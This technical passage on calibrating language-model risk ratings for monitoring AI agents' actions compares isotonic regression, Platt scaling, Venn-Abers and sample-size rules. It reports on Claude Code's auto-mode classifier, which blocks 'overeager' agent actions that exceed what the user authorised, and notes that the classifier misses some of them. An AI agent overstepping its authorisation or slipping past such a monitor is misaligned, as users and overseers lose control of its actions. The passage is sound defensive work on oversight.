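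Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) argue in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that the order constraint also acts as a regulariser, meaning a restriction that keeps a flexible model from fitting noise. Their argument uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful actions caught against the share of harmless ones flagged as the threshold moves. The area under this curve is the AUROC. They prove that isotonic regression turns the rater's curve into its convex hull, the lowest curve without dents that never falls below the original. The fit can therefore smooth out dents in the curve but can't improve the ranking beyond that.

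In the running example, the raw ratings have an AUROC of 0.860, and pooling 30 with 50 raises it to 0.865 on the calibration set. Without the order constraint, giving each rating its own observed rate would raise it to 0.870, by treating a rating of 30 as riskier than a rating of 50. That gain depends on three harmful actions against one, and a new sample could easily reverse it. With finely spaced scores, an unconstrained fit could put every action in its own bin and reach an AUROC of 1 on the calibration set by memorizing the labels.

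Berta and colleagues tested this on a classifier for two types of forest cover. As they allowed more bins, an unconstrained method kept improving on the calibration set but got worse on the test set. The isotonic version stopped adding bins at about the point where its test loss was lowest. This is good evidence for the claim about the middle of the curve but much weaker evidence about the ends, because both forest types are common and the researchers had to smooth the bin averages to prevent an infinite loss there.

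Isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on its calibration set, because each plateau's forecast equals its own harm rate, even if the plateau contains only one action. Zero error there is therefore no evidence that the forecasts will be well calibrated for new actions. For new actions, Rossellini and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/6), where n is the number of labels, whatever the true relationship between rating and harm. They note that no such guarantee is possible in general for Platt scaling. This theoretical advantage doesn't help much at realistic sizes, because halving n^(−1/6) takes 64 times as many labels. For 1,000 labels and four plateaus, the inequality in their proof gives a 95% limit above 1, but the error can't exceed 1 anyway. They consider the result loose. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana observed earlier that isotonic regression overfits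 small calibration sets more easily than Platt scaling because it has fewer constraints.

### Clipping, smoothing and merging

Vovk and colleagues say that isotonic regression has no standard method of regularisation. People instead use various fixes, each with a drawback.

Clipping replaces any forecast below a small value ε with ε, and any forecast above 1 − ε with 1 − ε. Silva Filho and colleagues call it common practice. Clipping makes log loss finite, but for decisions, an ε of 10⁻¹⁵ is no better than 0. The log loss also depends on ε. If one action rated 10 turns out harmful in a test set of 1,000, it adds 0.007 to the average log loss with ε = 0.001, and 0.035 with ε = 10⁻¹⁵. The second figure is nearly half of the fit's in-sample loss of 0.076. A published log loss for isotonic regression is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state their ε.

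A reviewer of the paper by Vovk and colleagues suggested adding two dummy actions before fitting, a harmful one rated below everything else and a harmless one rated above everything else. The harmful dummy breaks the order, so the algorithm pools it with the bottom group, and the forecast at 10 becomes 1/401, or 0.25%. The harmless dummy lowers the forecast at 90 to 10/81, or 12.3%. This is easy to implement and doesn't change the middle of the fit. The bottom forecast also depends on how many harmless actions are in its group, unlike a clipping value picked by habit. With 4,000 harmless actions instead of 400, the forecast would be 0.025%.

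Laplace smoothing applies the rule behind Platt's softer targets to each plateau. If h of a plateau's n actions are harmful, it replaces the rate h/n with (h + 1)/(n + 2). Berta and colleagues smooth their bin averages in this way. Adding one harmful and one harmless action pulls every plateau towards 50%, which is far too high when the base rate is 2%. In the running example, the average forecast rises from 2% to 2.36%, almost a fifth too high. Small plateaus change most, and the smoothing can even reverse their order. A plateau with 1 harmful action in 12 followed by one with 5 in 50 has rates of 8.3% and 10%, but after smoothing they become 14.3% and 11.5%. The team would then have to run the pooling algorithm again. Adding the extra actions in proportion to the base rate, say 0.2 harmful in 10, reduces the upward bias, but the team still has to choose how many actions to add.

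Merging the end plateaus, as Wüthrich and Ziegel did, bases each forecast on more data but removes a distinction between ratings. At the bottom of the running example, it would join the 400 actions rated 10 with the 400 rated 30 or 50, for a forecast of 4/800, or 0.5%. That merge is defensible because the labels don't firmly separate the two groups. If both had the same true rate, all four harmful actions would fall in the higher-rated group about 6% of the time. Merging the top two plateaus would be a mistake, because ratings of 70 and 90 would share a forecast of 8%, and a team with a threshold of 10% would stop reviewing the actions rated 90. Wüthrich and Ziegel chose their merge by looking at a plot. They mention that testing it on held-out data would be more rigorous, but that may not be feasible with few harmful actions.

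| Method | 10 | 30 and 50 | 70 | 90 | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 0% | 1.00% | 5.00% | 12.5% | 2.00% |
| Clipped at 0.1% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 5.00% | 12.5% | 2.04% |
| Two dummy actions | 0.25% | 1.00% | 5.00% | 12.3% | 2.09% |
| Laplace smoothing | 0.25% | 1.24% | 5.74% | 13.4% | 2.36% |
| Bottom plateaus merged | 0.50% | 0.50% | 5.00% | 12.5% | 2.00% |

Averaging over resamples can't repair the zero plateau and only partly improves the top of the curve, though it looks more principled than any of these fixes. The team draws many random samples from the calibration set, with replacement, fits isotonic regression to each and averages the fitted curves. The average has many small steps instead of a few large ones. The calibration set has no harmful action rated 10, so no resample has one either, and every fit and their average are 0 there. If a single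 harmful action has the highest rating, about 63% of resamples will include it and give that rating a forecast of 100%, so the average there stays at about 63% or above.

Another option, described in *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018), is to draw a smooth, increasing curve through selected points of the isotonic fit. This removes the jumps between plateaus, but if an end point is wrong, the curve is still wrong there. The same paper cites evidence that outlying scores strongly affect both isotonic regression and Platt scaling. For rare harms, the obvious outlier is a mislabelled action. One harmless action marked harmful at a very low rating is enough to move the end of the zero plateau, so it is worth checking the lowest-rated actions labelled harmful by hand before fitting.

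### Venn-Abers predictors

Venn-Abers predictors are a more cautious form of isotonic regression. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012) introduced them in response to evidence that isotonic regression sometimes gives poorly calibrated probabilities.

For each new action, the method adds the action to the calibration set and fits isotonic regression twice, labelling the action harmless in the first fit and harmful in the second. The two fits give two probabilities for the action, p₀ and p₁. For a new action rated 10, the first fit gives p₀ = 0/401 = 0% and the second gives p₁ = 1/401 ≈ 0.25%.

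If a team needs a single number, Vovk and colleagues recommend p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). It minimises the worst-case extra log loss compared with knowing which of the two probabilities to use. The table shows the results for the running example and for a rating of 99, which never occurs in the calibration set.

| New action's rating | p₀ (labelled harmless) | p₁ (labelled harmful) | Single number |
|---|---|---|---|
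| 10 | 0% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 30 | 1.00% | 1.25% | 1.24% |
| 50 | 1.00% | 1.32% | 1.32% |
| 70 | 4.96% | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 90 | 12.3% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| 99 | 12.3% | 100% | 53% |

The last row is the most useful. For a rating of 99, ordinary isotonic regression would usually extend the top plateau and forecast 12.5%, without indicating that it has no data there. The Venn-Abers pair is wide enough to make the lack of data obvious, and the sensible response is to send the action to a reviewer and label it.

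The width of the pairs for 70 and 90 measures how far one more label can move the fit. The pairs are much too narrow to be read as confidence intervals for the true rate. At a rating of 90, the pair runs only from 12.3% to 13.6%, because one more label hardly moves a fit that already has 80 labels at that rating. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 22%.

If the calibration actions and the new action are independent draws from the same population, the probability computed with the new action's correct label is perfectly calibrated. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives this guarantee from exchangeability, the weaker condition that the order of the actions carries no information. Nobody knows in advance which of the two probabilities to use, and merging them into one number loses the guarantee. The 2012 paper gives formulas for merging them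 but doesn't recommend it.

Merging also makes the average forecast too high when harms are rare. When both probabilities are small, the formula gives a result very close to p₁, the higher one. In the running example, the average forecast is 2.37%, which exceeds the base rate by about as much as with Laplace smoothing. The two methods agree exactly whenever the extra label doesn't change which ratings are pooled, which is the case for every rating in the calibration set except 50. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives a different formula, based on squared error, but its result is also close to p₁ for small probabilities. A team that needs the average to match the base rate would do better with the dummy actions.

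The single probability that Venn-Abers produces can't reach 0 or 1. With 980 harmless and 20 harmful actions, it always lies between 1/982 and 21/22, or about 0.1% and 95.5%. Vovk and colleagues show that Platt scaling with softer targets has the same limits. They also tested Venn-Abers on census income data, using 1,000 people for calibration and more than 40,000 for testing. Ordinary isotonic regression had an infinite log loss for all six classifiers. Venn-Abers had a finite loss for all six, lower than Platt scaling's each time, for example 0.512 against 0.523 for a decision tree (in base-2 logarithms). For that tree, its Brier score was only slightly better than isotonic regression's, at 0.4370 against 0.4378, so most of the benefit came from removing the zeros and ones. About a quarter of the people in that dataset are positives, and the comparison might look different if only 2% were.

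Venn–Abers prediction repeats isotonic regression for every query, and *Random Forest Calibration* mentions the extra computation as a drawback. If a rater has only five possible answers, the team can compute the results for all five once and reuse them. For continuous scores, Vovk and colleagues give a fast algorithm. *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors* (Petej and Vovk, 2026) extends the method to numerical outcomes of any size, which might suit a team that records how much money each action lost instead of a yes/no label.

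Agents' actions probably violate the guarantee's assumptions, because tool calls within one task share a goal, a user and often the same mistake. If all 10 harmful actions rated 90 came from two botched tasks, the 80 labels behind that 12.5% would carry much less information than 80 independent cases, and neither the Venn-Abers pair nor the Wilson interval would reflect this. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), which applies Venn-Abers to predicting when drivers will change lanes, acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold for its data but still uses the pair as a sign of uncertainty.

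## How many labelled actions does each method need?

Which method a team can use depends largely on how many of its labelled actions are harmful. At a base rate of 2%, 1,000 labelled actions include only about 20 harmful ones. That is enough to fit an intercept and usually a slope, but isotonic regression on finely spaced scores probably needs hundreds of harmful actions. The usual advice is a total sample size, typically 1,000, with no minimum number of harmful actions.

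### Where the 1,000-sample rule comes from

*Probability calibration*, a page in the user guide for the popular Python library scikit-learn, advises that isotonic regression will do as well as Platt scaling or better with more than about 1,000 samples, and credits Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. In *Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets*, Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues (2020) give a minimum of about 1,000 to 2,000 samples, depending on the learning algorithm.

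The clearest evidence comes from learning curves, which show how the error changes as the calibration set grows. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the scores of boosted decision trees, repeatedly doubling the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases. They ran ten trials on each of eight problems, including census income, forest cover, letter recognition, particle physics and two medical datasets, and averaged the squared error across them.

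Platt scaling and isotonic regression both improved on the raw scores, even with very small calibration sets. Platt scaling did better below about 2,000 cases, which the researchers attributed to isotonic regression overfitting. In their main experiment, which used cross-validation instead of a fixed calibration set, average log loss was almost the same, at 0.380 for Platt scaling and 0.381 for isotonic regression, and Platt scaling did better on six of the eight problems. The study therefore gives good evidence against using isotonic regression on small samples, but little evidence that switching to it on larger ones helps much.

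Two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to risk ratings. First, a boosted model adds up the votes of up to 2,048 trees, so its scores can take many values, while a language model using a rubric may return only five, which helps isotonic regression. Second, only one of the eight problems, the letter task, had rare positives (3%). Squared errors are small when positives are rare, so that task had little influence on the average. The crossover at 2,000 cases therefore mostly describes problems where both outcomes are common.

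### Why the number of harmful actions matters more than the total

Suppose a team trusts the spacing of its ratings and fits only an intercept. With N₊ harmful and N₋ harmless actions, the standard error of the log-odds is about:

√(1/N₊ + 1/N₋)

In this formula, the standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 20 harmful and 980 harmless actions, it is 0.226. Removing 880 of the harmless actions would raise it only to 0.245, but removing ten of the harmful ones instead would raise it to 0.318.

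With 20 harmful actions in 1,000, the 95% range for the base rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%. This range comes from going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logit of 2%, which is −3.89, and converting the endpoints back to probabilities.

| Harmful actions | Total labelled at a 2% base rate | 95% range for the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 0.8% to 4.7% |
| 10 | 500 | 1.1% to 3.7% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.3% to 3.1% |
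| 50 | 2,500 | 1.5% to 2.6% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 1.7% to 2.3% |

The formula also shows that a rule based only on the total number of labelled actions can be badly wrong, because the total needed depends on the base rate. A calibration set of 2,000 actions, half of them harmful, gives a standard error of 0.045. At a base rate of 2%, the same standard error requires about 25,500 labelled actions, 510 of them harmful.

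Researchers who build clinical prediction models have long counted events (patients who have the outcome). An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per fitted parameter. By that rule, Platt scaling needs 20 harmful actions to fit its two parameters, and beta calibration needs 30 to fit its three. Later guidance describes the rule as too crude, because the number needed also depends on the base rate and on how well the model discriminates. For checking an existing model on new patients, common advice is to have at least 100 events, or about 200 to draw a flexible calibration curve. At a base rate of 2%, that would take about 5,000 or 10,000 labelled actions, respectively.

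These rules were made for models with many predictors or for validation studies, so they are only a loose guide to fitting one curve to one rating. But they do suggest that 20 harmful actions is a small number by the standards of researchers who have studied this question for decades.

### How quickly the error shrinks

For a map with a fixed number of parameters, the random error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. If the true curve has a shape the map can't produce, the fit approaches the closest curve it can produce, and more labels don't remove the remaining error.

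Isotonic regression has no fixed shape to get wrong, but on near-continuous scores it learns more slowly. A wide plateau averages over more actions and so has less noise, but it also blurs any real rise in risk across its width. At the best compromise, the error at a typical score shrinks like n^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many labels. (The slower n^(−1/6) in the previous section is a worst-case guarantee for calibration error.)

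With K rating levels, the error of isotonic regression again shrinks at the faster rate, n^(−1/2). This is because each level's forecast is a simple average, the harm rate observed among its labelled actions, once there are enough labels to settle the order of the levels. Each level still needs enough labels of its own. If the true harm rate at a rating of 10 is 0.2%, a team would need about 10,000 labelled actions with that rating to see 20 harmful ones.

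The next table compares three fits to the running example and gives a 95% range in brackets after each forecast. The last column uses each rating's own harm rate, which is also the isotonic forecast at these three ratings.

| Rating | Intercept only | Platt on the logit | Rating's own harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19% (0.12% to 0.29%) | 0.17% (0.05% to 0.63%) | 0% (0% to 0.95%) |
| 70 | 3.8% (2.4% to 5.8%) | 3.7% (2.4% to 5.9%) | 5.0% (2.3% to 10.5%) |
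| 90 | 13.1% (8.7% to 19.2%) | 13.4% (7.9% to 22.0%) | 12.5% (6.9% to 21.5%) |

At a rating of 90, where half of the harmful actions are, Platt scaling is no more precise than counting. It is more precise at low ratings, where it also uses data from the higher ratings. Fitting only the intercept gives an even narrower range at a rating of 10, even though the calibration set has no harmful actions there. That precision comes from assuming the shape of the curve, and if the assumption is wrong, the true rate can easily fall outside the range.

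According to the scikit-learn documentation, Platt scaling can have trouble with highly imbalanced data because it works best when each class's scores are normally distributed with the same variance. Rare positives don't violate that condition by themselves. In the running example, the logits of the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1 among harmful actions and 1.4 among harmless ones, and these are close enough for a single slope to fit well.

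### What newer comparisons add

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured how many labels each method needed for a model that picks one of several listed options and reports its confidence. They split 1,065 synthetic questions into groups by question type and number of options and fitted a separate map to each group. Temperature scaling came close to its lowest calibration error with 10 labelled items per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 to get comparably low, and isotonic regression about 80. With 320 per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error of all.

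Those numbers are small, but the model was wrong on roughly 31% of the questions, so 80 items included about 25 errors and 20 items about six. If the number of examples of the rarer outcome sets the requirement, a 2% base rate would raise 20 items to about 300 and 80 to about 1,200. This conversion is rough because the experiment calibrated confidence in an answer rather than the risk of an action, another language model made the labels, and the lower limit on calibration error is an easy target to meet. The ordering of the methods is more useful than the counts. Each calibration map also needs enough labels of its own, so a team that fits separate maps for its email agent and its server agent needs enough harmful actions from each.

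In *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling*, Fonseca and Lopes (2017) found that isotonic regression generally gave better Brier scores than Platt scaling on 18 sets of consumer loans. They trained three kinds of model on the oldest 60% of each dataset, calibrated on the next 20% and tested on the most recent 20%. Defaults were fairly rare, with a median rate of about 6%, but most datasets had tens of thousands of loans. With 30,000 loans and a 6% default rate, the calibration set would hold 6,000 loans, including 360 defaults. The result fits the idea that isotonic regression needs hundreds of positives but doesn't test it, because Fonseca and Lopes never varied the size of the calibration set. They list learning curves as further work.

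Both methods did less well in a larger benchmark, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), which applied five calibration methods to 21 classifiers on real tabular datasets. The table shows four of the five methods.

| Method | Average change in log loss | Share of cases where log loss improved | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venn-Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% | −4.1% |
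| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.9% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | not given here |
| Isotonic regression | slightly worse | not given here | −3.7% |

Isotonic regression improved the average Brier score but worsened the average log loss, a pattern that a few forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 would produce. Platt scaling improved log loss in only about half of the cases, partly because several of the strongest classifiers were already well calibrated. Manokhin and Grønhaug also note that holding out a calibration set left less data to train the classifier, which may have caused some of the damage. Neither problem should affect a team recalibrating a language model's risk ratings, because those ratings are usually poorly calibrated and the team didn't train the model. The result is still a reason to compare any fitted map with the raw ratings before using it.

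The most direct challenge to the 1,000-sample rule is a small experiment in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 graded art critiques from 1 to 5, and the researchers fitted a sigmoid curve and an isotonic map to predict human experts' grades from Claude's, then tested both on 155 held-out critiques.

| Training critiques | Isotonic, mean absolute error | Sigmoid, mean absolute error |
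|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.461 | 0.457 |
| 100 | 0.445 | 0.450 |
| 200 | 0.443 | 0.447 |
| 295 | 0.449 | 0.446 |

Isotonic regression had the lower error at 100 and 200 critiques, far below 1,000, but the gaps are at most 0.005, and at 100 critiques the error varied by about 0.01 from one random draw to the next. Calibration of either kind barely improved on the raw grades, which had an error of 0.454. The setting also suited isotonic regression, because the judge's overall grade is the mean of five whole-number scores and can take only 21 values, and because each expert grade is a number on a scale, which carries more information than a yes/no label for a rare event. The experiment is decent evidence that 1,000 isn't a hard minimum when the rater uses a coarse scale, but it doesn't show what would happen with two harmful actions in a set of 100.

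### How few harmful actions a developer may have

Even a company that builds the agent can find it difficult to collect 50 real harmful actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a language-model classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 10,000 real tool calls from employees and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic says the set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label it.

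The two sets are separate, so dividing 52 by 10,000 doesn't give a base rate. The 52 are also the cases people noticed, and unnoticed harmful actions could have quite different ratings.

The classifier gives a verdict, so there is no rating to recalibrate, but its error rates show how having few examples makes an estimate less precise. It blocked 0.4% of the real traffic, or about 40 calls in 10,000, with a 95% range of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. It missed 17% of the overeager actions, or about nine of the 52, with a range of roughly 9% to 30%.

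Fifty-two harmful actions would be enough to fit an intercept and a slope for recalibration. If the ratings were distributed as in the running example, the slope's standard error would fall from 0.19 to about 0.12. Isotonic regression on token probabilities would still estimate its highest probability from only a handful of cases.

A team can get more positives by creating them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test in which 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session with one permission prompt swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The test had twenty times as many positives as the real set, but they would be much less useful if they were repeats of a few commands than if all 1,053 were different.

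Planted dangerous actions may be easier to recognise than real ones. In the first evaluation, the classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, compared with 17% of the real overeager actions. These are different kinds of harm, so the comparison isn't clean. But if a rater gives planted actions a score of 95 and real mistakes 60, a map fitted to the planted actions will have too steep a slope and will underestimate the risk of real mistakes. Planted actions are useful for testing whether a guard works at all, but a team should prefer real cases for fitting a map, even if it has only 50.

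### Oversampling and the intercept correction

Since extra harmless labels add little precision, a team can save a lot of work by including harmful actions at a higher rate than they occur. It might keep every harmful action from its incident log and draw a random sample of harmless ones. With 20 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones, the standard error formula gives 0.245, close to the 0.226 for all 1,000 actions.

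A map fitted to such a set gives probabilities that are far too high, because it learns the sample's share of harmful actions. The remedy is the same intercept shift that adjusts a map to a new base rate, since oversampling leaves the slope of a correctly specified logistic model unchanged. If s is the share of harmful actions in the calibration set and π is the base rate in deployment:

b(deployment) = b(sample) + logit(π) − logit(s)

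For a sample that is 50% harmful and a base rate of 2%, the shift is −3.89 − 0 = −3.89, which divides all the odds by 49. On a balanced version of the running example, Platt scaling should give a slope of 1.03 and an intercept of −0.23. An action rated 90 would then get a forecast of 88%. After the correction, the intercept is −4.12 and the forecast is 13.4%, as before. The same shift works for isotonic regression if the team applies it to the logit of each plateau, although a plateau at zero stays at zero.

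The correction requires a base rate from another source, and any error in that rate carries over to the forecasts. If the true base rate is 4% instead of 2%, for example, the forecast at a score of 90 should be 24%. With a random sample of 1,000 actions, the base rate could still be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.1%, and that uncertainty alone puts the forecast at 90 between 9% and 19%. Oversampling therefore reduces the number of labelled actions needed to learn the slope, but it doesn't replace a random sample for setting the overall level.

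A team without an incident log doesn't know which actions are harmful until it has labelled them, so it can't select actions by outcome, but it can select them by rating. In the running example, labelling all 200 actions rated 70 or 90 and a quarter of the other 800 takes 400 labels and finds about 17 harmful actions. Labelling 400 actions at random would find about eight.

The intercept correction is wrong for this design, because selecting by rating changes how many actions have each rating but not the harm rate at each rating, which is what the map estimates. The team should instead count each low-rated action four times in the fit, so that the average forecast still refers to the whole population. Ordinary software will then give the wrong standard errors, because the repeated actions aren't new evidence. The map also becomes less reliable at low ratings, where it may depend on one harmful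 action counted four times.

A team with almost no labels can still fit the intercept-only map if it has a good estimate of the base rate. It assumes a slope of 1 and adjusts b until the average forecast over a large random sample of unlabelled ratings equals the estimated base rate.

### Choosing the number of parameters

With few harmful actions, the slope is the first parameter to become unstable. Penalised logistic regression handles this by charging the fit for extreme values. For recalibration, it makes sense to penalise the distance from 1, because a slope of 1 leaves the spacing of the ratings alone:

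minimise total log loss + (λ/2)(a − 1)²

The intercept should stay unpenalised so that the average forecast still matches the data. A λ of zero gives ordinary Platt scaling, and a very large λ gives the intercept-only map. Setting λ = 4 is equivalent to a prior belief that the slope is probably between 0 and 2. In the running example, this moves the slope only from 1.028 to about 1.025. With only three harmful actions and an unpenalised slope of 2, it would reduce the slope to about 1.5. Many software packages penalise the slope's distance from 0 instead of 1 by default, which pulls the forecasts towards a constant, so the team should check this setting.

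Firth's method, a different penalty that statisticians often use for rare events, keeps the slope finite even when the ratings separate the two classes perfectly. It also pushes forecasts towards 50%, which would raise the average forecast in the running example from 2.00% to about 2.09%. Refitting the intercept afterwards removes this increase.

Instead of shrinking the slope, a team can test whether a slope is needed at all. Clinical researchers use a closed testing procedure to decide how much of an old model to update for new patients. It starts with the most complex update and selects the simplest one that the test doesn't reject, which keeps the overall chance of an unnecessary update at about 5%. The clinical version can re-estimate every coefficient in the model, but for a single rating, beta calibration can serve as the most complex option. The test compares updates by their deviance,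 which is twice the total log loss.

| Map | Fitted parameters | Deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 0 | 1,078.9 |
| Intercept only | 1 | 156.3 |
| Platt on the logit | 2 | 156.2 |
| Beta calibration | 3 | 155.7 |

1. Compare beta calibration with the raw ratings. The deviance falls by 923, and the 5% threshold for three extra parameters is 7.8, so the ratings need some correction.
2. Compare beta calibration with the intercept-only map. The deviance falls by only 0.5, and the threshold for two extra parameters is 6.0. The procedure stops here and keeps the intercept-only map.
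3. If that second difference had exceeded the threshold, the team would have compared beta calibration with Platt scaling, where the threshold for one extra parameter is 3.8.

Isotonic regression doesn't fit into this sequence, because the data determine how many plateaus it has. A team would have to compare it with the other methods by cross-validation, fitting on part of the labels and scoring the rest. According to scikit-learn, calibration fails if the part used for fitting has no positives, so each part should get its share of the harmful actions. If there are 20 harmful actions and five parts, each part gets four, which is too few to distinguish methods that differ slightly.

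The closed test has the same weakness with small counts. If the true slope were 0.7, the test would fail to detect the difference from 1 roughly two times in three on a calibration set with 20 harmful actions. The team would then keep a slope of 1 and forecast about 0.2% at a rating of 10, when the true rate was nearly 0.5%. Where missing a harm at a low rating would be very serious, a penalised slope is the safer choice, even if the test favours fixing the slope at 1.

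## What do the methods assume about the order of the ratings, and what do they do to it?

All three methods work best when harm becomes more common as the rating rises. In the running example it mostly does, although actions rated 30 were harmful slightly more often than actions rated 50. The methods each handle such a reversal differently, and they also differ in what they do to an order that is already good. Isotonic regression can give two ratings the same probability, and a review threshold then can't separate them.

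### Ratings that run the wrong way

The simplest mistake is to read a scale backwards, for example by forgetting to reverse the safety scores in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. Suppose this happened in the running example, swapping ratings of 10 with 90 and 30 with 70.

| Method | Fit to the flipped ratings | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | T grows without limit and every forecast approaches 50% | 0.693 |
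| Platt scaling | slope of −1.03, with the same forecast for each action as before | 0.078 |
| Isotonic regression | a single plateau at 2% | 0.098 |

Temperature scaling can't reverse the order of the ratings because T has to be positive, so its best fit flattens the forecasts instead. Isotonic regression merges all 1,000 actions into one block at the base rate. Platt scaling recovers every forecast by fitting a negative slope, which logistic regression allows. It fits a negative slope whenever the harmful actions have a lower average logit than the harmless ones.

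A team that finds a negative slope should look for the cause before using the map. The scale may be backwards, or the model may have rated something other than the harm recorded in the labels. The slope can also be negative by chance. If the true slope were 0.5 and the calibration set had only three harmful actions, the fitted slope would be negative roughly 10% to 15% of the time, and reviewers would then see the lowest-rated actions first. The penalty that pulls the slope towards 1 makes this less likely.

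A positive slope doesn't prove that the order is right, either. In Shen's experiments, the fitted slope was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task, but in five of them the AUROC on the test questions was below 0.5, so confidence ranked the answers slightly worse than chance.

Platt scaling has only one slope, so it can't adjust to a local reversal. Its forecast follows the trend across all five ratings, rising from 0.7% at a rating of 30 to 1.6% at 50. Isotonic regression gives both ratings 1%. If harm really were more common at 30 than at 50, both maps would be wrong, but isotonic regression's would be less so.

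### Why action ratings get out of order

An impact scale can rank a less likely harm above a more likely one even when the model applies the scale perfectly. On the scale that Pan and colleagues used, the payroll transfer described earlier could score 0.9 and a file edit that goes wrong one time in fifty could score 0.3, although the edit is 200 times as likely to do harm.

The rubric in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* mixes likelihood with severity. "Possible" harm occurs in relatively rare scenarios, and "likely" harm occurs in common ones. Mild harm is small and often reversible, such as deleting a file the user can restore from the trash. Severe harm is often irreversible and includes financial losses above $1,000. On the reversed scale, "Possible Mild Risk" scores 1, while "Likely Mild Risk" and "Possible Severe Risk" both score 2.

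When labels share a score of 2, the harm rate at that score depends on the mix of labels, so sharing a score doesn't reverse the order by itself. Suppose a team counts any harm, mild or severe, and the true rates are 4% for "Possible Mild Risk", 20% for "Likely Mild Risk" and 1% for "Possible Severe Risk". If nine in ten of the actions that score 2 are "Possible Severe Risk" and the rest are "Likely Mild Risk", the harm rate at 2 is 2.9%, below the 4% at a score of 1. With an even split, it is 10.5%. The same rubric could therefore put the scores in the right order for one agent but not for another.

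Pooling different types of action can also reverse the order. The next table splits the 400 actions rated 30 or 50 in the running example into two invented types.

| Type of action | Rated 30 | Rated 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Server commands | 3 of 100 harmful (3%) | 1 of 25 harmful (4%) |
| Document edits | 0 of 150 harmful (0%) | 0 of 125 harmful (0%) |
| Both types | 3 of 250 harmful (1.2%) | 1 of 150 harmful (0.67%) |

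Server commands rated 50 are harmful more often than those rated 30, and document edits are harmless at both ratings. The combined rate of harm is still lower at 50 than at 30, because server commands make up 40% of the actions rated 30 but only 17% of those rated 50. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Isotonic regression forecasts a 1% chance of harm for all 400 actions, which is far too low for the server commands and too high for the document edits.

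### Errors that a single map misses

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, separate the errors that recalibration can fix from those it can't. They split the expected Brier score of a recalibrated score into three parts:

expected Brier score = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error

The outcome noise would remain even for a forecaster who used everything known about each action. The hidden information is the variation in true risk among actions with the same rating. The mapping error is the average squared gap between the map's forecast and the true rate at each rating, and it is the only part a new map can change. If the true rate falls anywhere as the rating rises, a map that must keep the ratings in order can't remove all the mapping error. Dey and colleagues call the remainder the pooling gap.

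If the rates in the table above were correct, the pooling gap would be about 0.0000027 and the hidden information about 0.000087, some 33 times larger. Both are small because harm is rare. A team that noticed the reversal between 30 and 50 would gain little from a map that allowed the reversal, and much more from using the type of action.

No check of the map's own calibration would reveal the hidden part. Dey and colleagues describe a model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time, but its wrong answers all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, yet anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every mistake.

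Language models do make errors of this kind. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for groups of similar inputs on which a model was consistently overconfident or underconfident. They trained a small network to place inputs with similar errors close together, then averaged the errors of neighbours. They applied this method to twelve models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worse of the two regions (overconfident or underconfident) exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That region held 41% of the test cases on average.

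Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved calibration overall, but less consistently inside these regions, and they often worsened calibration for inputs that were already well calibrated. A correction based on the errors of neighbouring inputs reduced the error in both kinds of region. Its advantage over isotonic regression was largest where errors varied most between inputs. In several model families this variation grew with model size, so a larger rater's errors won't necessarily be more uniform.

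The study is good evidence that a single map can hide large errors that cancel out. It is weaker evidence about risk ratings, because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, on exam questions and human preferences, where both outcomes are common. Their correction also has to learn which inputs resemble each other, and 20 harmful actions would hardly be enough for that.

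*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found a similar cancellation in decisions closer to an agent's work. It inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often the model handed a decision to a human. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions, the estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low on loan approvals to 27 points too high on content moderation. A single correction fitted to all of these decisions would have changed the estimates very little.

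### Testing the order with few harmful actions

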